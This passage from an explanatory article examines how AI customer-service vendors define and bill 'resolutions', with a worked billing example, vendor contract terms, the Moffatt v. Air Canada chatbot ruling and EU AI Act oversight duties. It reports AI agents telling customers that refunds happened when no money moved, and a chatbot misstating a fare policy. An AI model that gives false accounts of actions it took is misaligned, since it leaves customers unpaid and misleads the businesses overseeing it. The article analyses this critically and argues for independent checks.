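This is stricter than counting silence, but the model reads the conversation and not the payment records. It would probably reject a vague reply about refunds taking five to seven days, but it can't detect that "I've refunded your $80" is false when no money has moved. The 72-hour wait doesn't help much either, because a bank transfer can take longer and a customer who is still expecting the money has no reason to write. Intercom's rule is better in this one respect, because the charge is cancelled if the customer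 comes back to the same conversation two weeks later, though not if the customer phones instead. In August 2026, a poster on Intercom's forum asked whether any buyers measure this (*Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*).

### One month, two bills

Suppose the retailer's agent has 30,000 conversations in a month. Staff take over 4,000 of them, none through a handover set out in the retailer's procedures. In the other 26,000, the customer gets an answer and never writes again.

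| What happened | Conversations | Charged under Intercom's definition | Charged under Zendesk's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff took over | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer confirmed that the answer helped | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Customer fell silent; a model would pass the conversation | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Customer fell silent; a model would not pass it | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| **Total charged** | | **26,000** | **21,000** |
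| **Bill at list price** | | **$25,740** | **$31,500** |

These figures leave out subscriptions and included allowances, and they assume that Zendesk's model passes every conversation in which the customer confirmed the answer. If both companies charged $0.99, Zendesk's stricter definition would save the retailer $4,950, but at list prices it costs $5,760 more. At those prices, Zendesk's bill is smaller only if its model rejects more than 34% of the conversations that Intercom would charge for, and here it rejects 19%.

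Neither total shows how many customers got what they were owed. At the rate of false success in the τ²-bench retail tasks, around 3,000 of these customers would have been told about a refund or exchange that never happened. If none of them wrote back, each vendor could charge for all 3,000, which comes to $2,970 at Intercom's price and $4,500 at Zendesk's.

The dashboard can also give a different impression from the bill. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the reported resolution rate, which used to include only verified resolutions, now also includes contained ones. In this example, the change raises the rate from 70% (21,000 of 30,000) to 87% (26,000 of 30,000). Zendesk told buyers to expect a rise, but a manager who missed the announcement could report a 17-point improvement to the board even though the agent hadn't changed.

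### Whose definition should count?

Vendors have a reasonable case for one standard definition. Zendesk removed buyers' custom definitions of a resolution in February 2026, arguing that they measured mechanical events that don't necessarily show whether a customer got help (Zendesk, 2025). A standard definition also lets a buyer compare one month with another, and it saves both sides from arguing over every invoice. Without one, a buyer could define a result so narrowly that the buyer hardly ever had to pay.

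Candace Marshall, a marketing executive at Zendesk, says that loose definitions of resolution reward vendors for ending conversations. In one of her examples, a customer asks about a double charge, reads "Let me look into that", and leaves. She claims that other vendors count this as resolved, though it probably wouldn't count under Intercom's current rules, because Fin, Intercom's agent, hasn't given an answer. She also describes Zendesk's standard as the highest in the industry, a claim in which she has a commercial interest.

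The argument for letting the buyer set the criteria is that a vendor can't know what the buyer needs. The retailer needs people with a valid claim to get their money, but the vendor's evaluator doesn't read the payment records that would show whether they did. The vendor also has a financial interest in the result, since Zendesk earns $1.50 when its model passes a conversation handled by its own agent. This doesn't mean that the model is lenient, and Zendesk would lose customers if it were caught overcharging, but an accounts department wouldn't let a supplier certify its own deliveries without some check. Zendesk's *Supplemental Terms* (2026) also allow the company to adjust how it excludes results from the count, so the bill can change even if the agent stays the same.

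Intercom gives buyers some say in what counts as success, but mostly by letting them add to the definition. They can design a handover that counts as a success, but they can't stop a customer's silence from counting as one.

The retailer and its vendor needn't agree on one definition. The retailer needs one for paying the vendor and another for deciding whether customers got the right result, and it gets into trouble if it uses the vendor's definition for both. It can keep its own acceptance criteria and check the billed conversations against them each month. Sher explains where to find each conversation that Intercom charged for, and in May Zendesk (2026) added a table of the tickets behind its count. The retailer can then use a query to match every promised refund with the payment records. If a refund doesn't match, the retailer needs to pay the customer and may be able to dispute the vendor's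 charge.

The dispute may be hard to win. Zendesk accepts disputes about the number of resolutions if the buyer raises them in good faith before payment is due, or within 30 days of an invoice that is payable at once. But its definition of a resolution depends on the text of the conversation, so a retailer that proves a promised refund was never paid hasn't necessarily shown that Zendesk misapplied the definition. Intercom's pricing descriptions don't set out a way to dispute a single resolution. A buyer who cares about this should negotiate terms before signing, such as a clause that a promised refund doesn't count as a resolution unless the payment records confirm it within ten days.

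### What the contract leaves with the buyer

Even when a vendor charges by result, it may guarantee little about that result. In its standard contract, Zendesk (2025) promises that its services will work materially as documented, but not that they will meet the buyer's business or legal requirements. The buyer is "solely responsible" for determining whether they do. Under Zendesk's terms for AI agents, the buyer alone is also responsible for operating them lawfully.

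With some exceptions, neither side can claim lost sales or lost goodwill from the other, and total liability can't exceed what the buyer paid or owed in the previous 12 months. For a retailer with the $31,500 bill above, that limit is about $378,000, and most errors would cost far less. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the retailer loses $200 on the figures used earlier, and would get back only $1.50 even if Zendesk cancelled the charge.

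These are standard terms, and a large buyer can often negotiate better ones. The division is defensible because the retailer wrote the refund policy and can see the payment records. But it gives the vendor a small stake in each verdict and the retailer a much larger one, so the retailer has more reason to check it.

### When a chatbot misstates the policy

A contract between a retailer and its vendor doesn't settle what the retailer owes its customers. The best-known case on that question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024.

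After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a normal ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow the reduction after travel. Moffatt took the flight and applied, but the airline refused.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission, because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot, and that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, it was liable for negligent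 misrepresentation and had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The tribunal didn't ask who had written the chatbot's acceptance criteria, or whether it had any, but the test of reasonable care gives a company a reason to have some. The reply would have failed a criterion as simple as "the answer agrees with the published fare policy". A company that could show such a criterion, a recent test and a person who acted on the results would have a better argument that it had taken care than one that could show only a vendor's resolution rate. Moffatt left the conversation satisfied, so it might well have counted as resolved.

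The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave information, not an agent that moved money. Air Canada also provided little evidence about how the chatbot worked. Another court could rule differently on different facts, such as a customer obviously tricking an agent into promising a free flight. But the argument that the software was responsible for itself failed in the only widely known case where a company tried it.

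### What the EU requires of vendors and deployers

The EU's AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. In the retailer's case, the vendor would usually be the provider and the retailer would be the deployer.

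| | Vendor, mainly under Article 14 | Deployer, under Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | Give the job to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
| Understanding | Enable those people to understand the system's limits and to stay alert to automation bias | Use the system according to the vendor's instructions |
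| Intervention | Enable them to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it | Monitor it, and suspend its use and inform the vendor if it presents a serious risk |
| Records | Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

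They probably won't apply to the refund agent, because refunds for jackets aren't on the list. They probably would apply if the retailer used a similar agent to decide which customers could buy on credit.

Neither article states who must write the acceptance criteria. Article 9 comes closest, because it requires the vendor of a high-risk system to define metrics and thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, and then to test the system against them. But the vendor defines that purpose for all its buyers, and its thresholds might be too loose for one of them. A lender could buy a credit agent that met every threshold in its documentation and still find that it rejected more good applicants than the lender could accept. The Act leaves it to the lender to notice this and decide what to do.

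Under Article 25, a deployer also takes on the vendor's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or starts using an ordinary one for a high-risk purpose. A retailer that adapted its refund agent to assess credit could therefore become responsible for the testing as well.

### Does responsibility move when the evaluator is automated?

The vendor and the retailer each keep their own responsibilities, whether a person or a model gives the verdicts. The vendor must deliver what its documentation describes and, for high-risk systems in the EU, will have to design for oversight and test against defined thresholds. A contract can make the vendor repay the retailer for certain losses, but the customer with the missing $80 didn't sign that contract and can still complain to the retailer.

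Someone is still responsible even when no person decided the individual case. Air Canada argued nearly the opposite and lost. The same argument would fail inside a company with a proper approval record, since the record names whoever let the evaluator's verdicts trigger payments.

A more serious problem in both versions is that a person can be responsible for verdicts they have no practical way to check. If the retailer buys an agent whose vendor defines success, runs the evaluator and can change it without notice, the refunds manager still answers for the results. The World Economic Forum wants authority to stay aligned with accountability for outcomes, but a purchasing department can separate the two by signing a standard contract the manager has never read.

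The manager should therefore approve the vendor's definition of success in the same way as the retailer's own criteria, with a version, evidence and a date. If the vendor won't give notice of changes or supply the records needed to test its verdicts, the retailer can still use the agent to answer questions, but shouldn't let the vendor's verdict release a payment or close a customer's claim.
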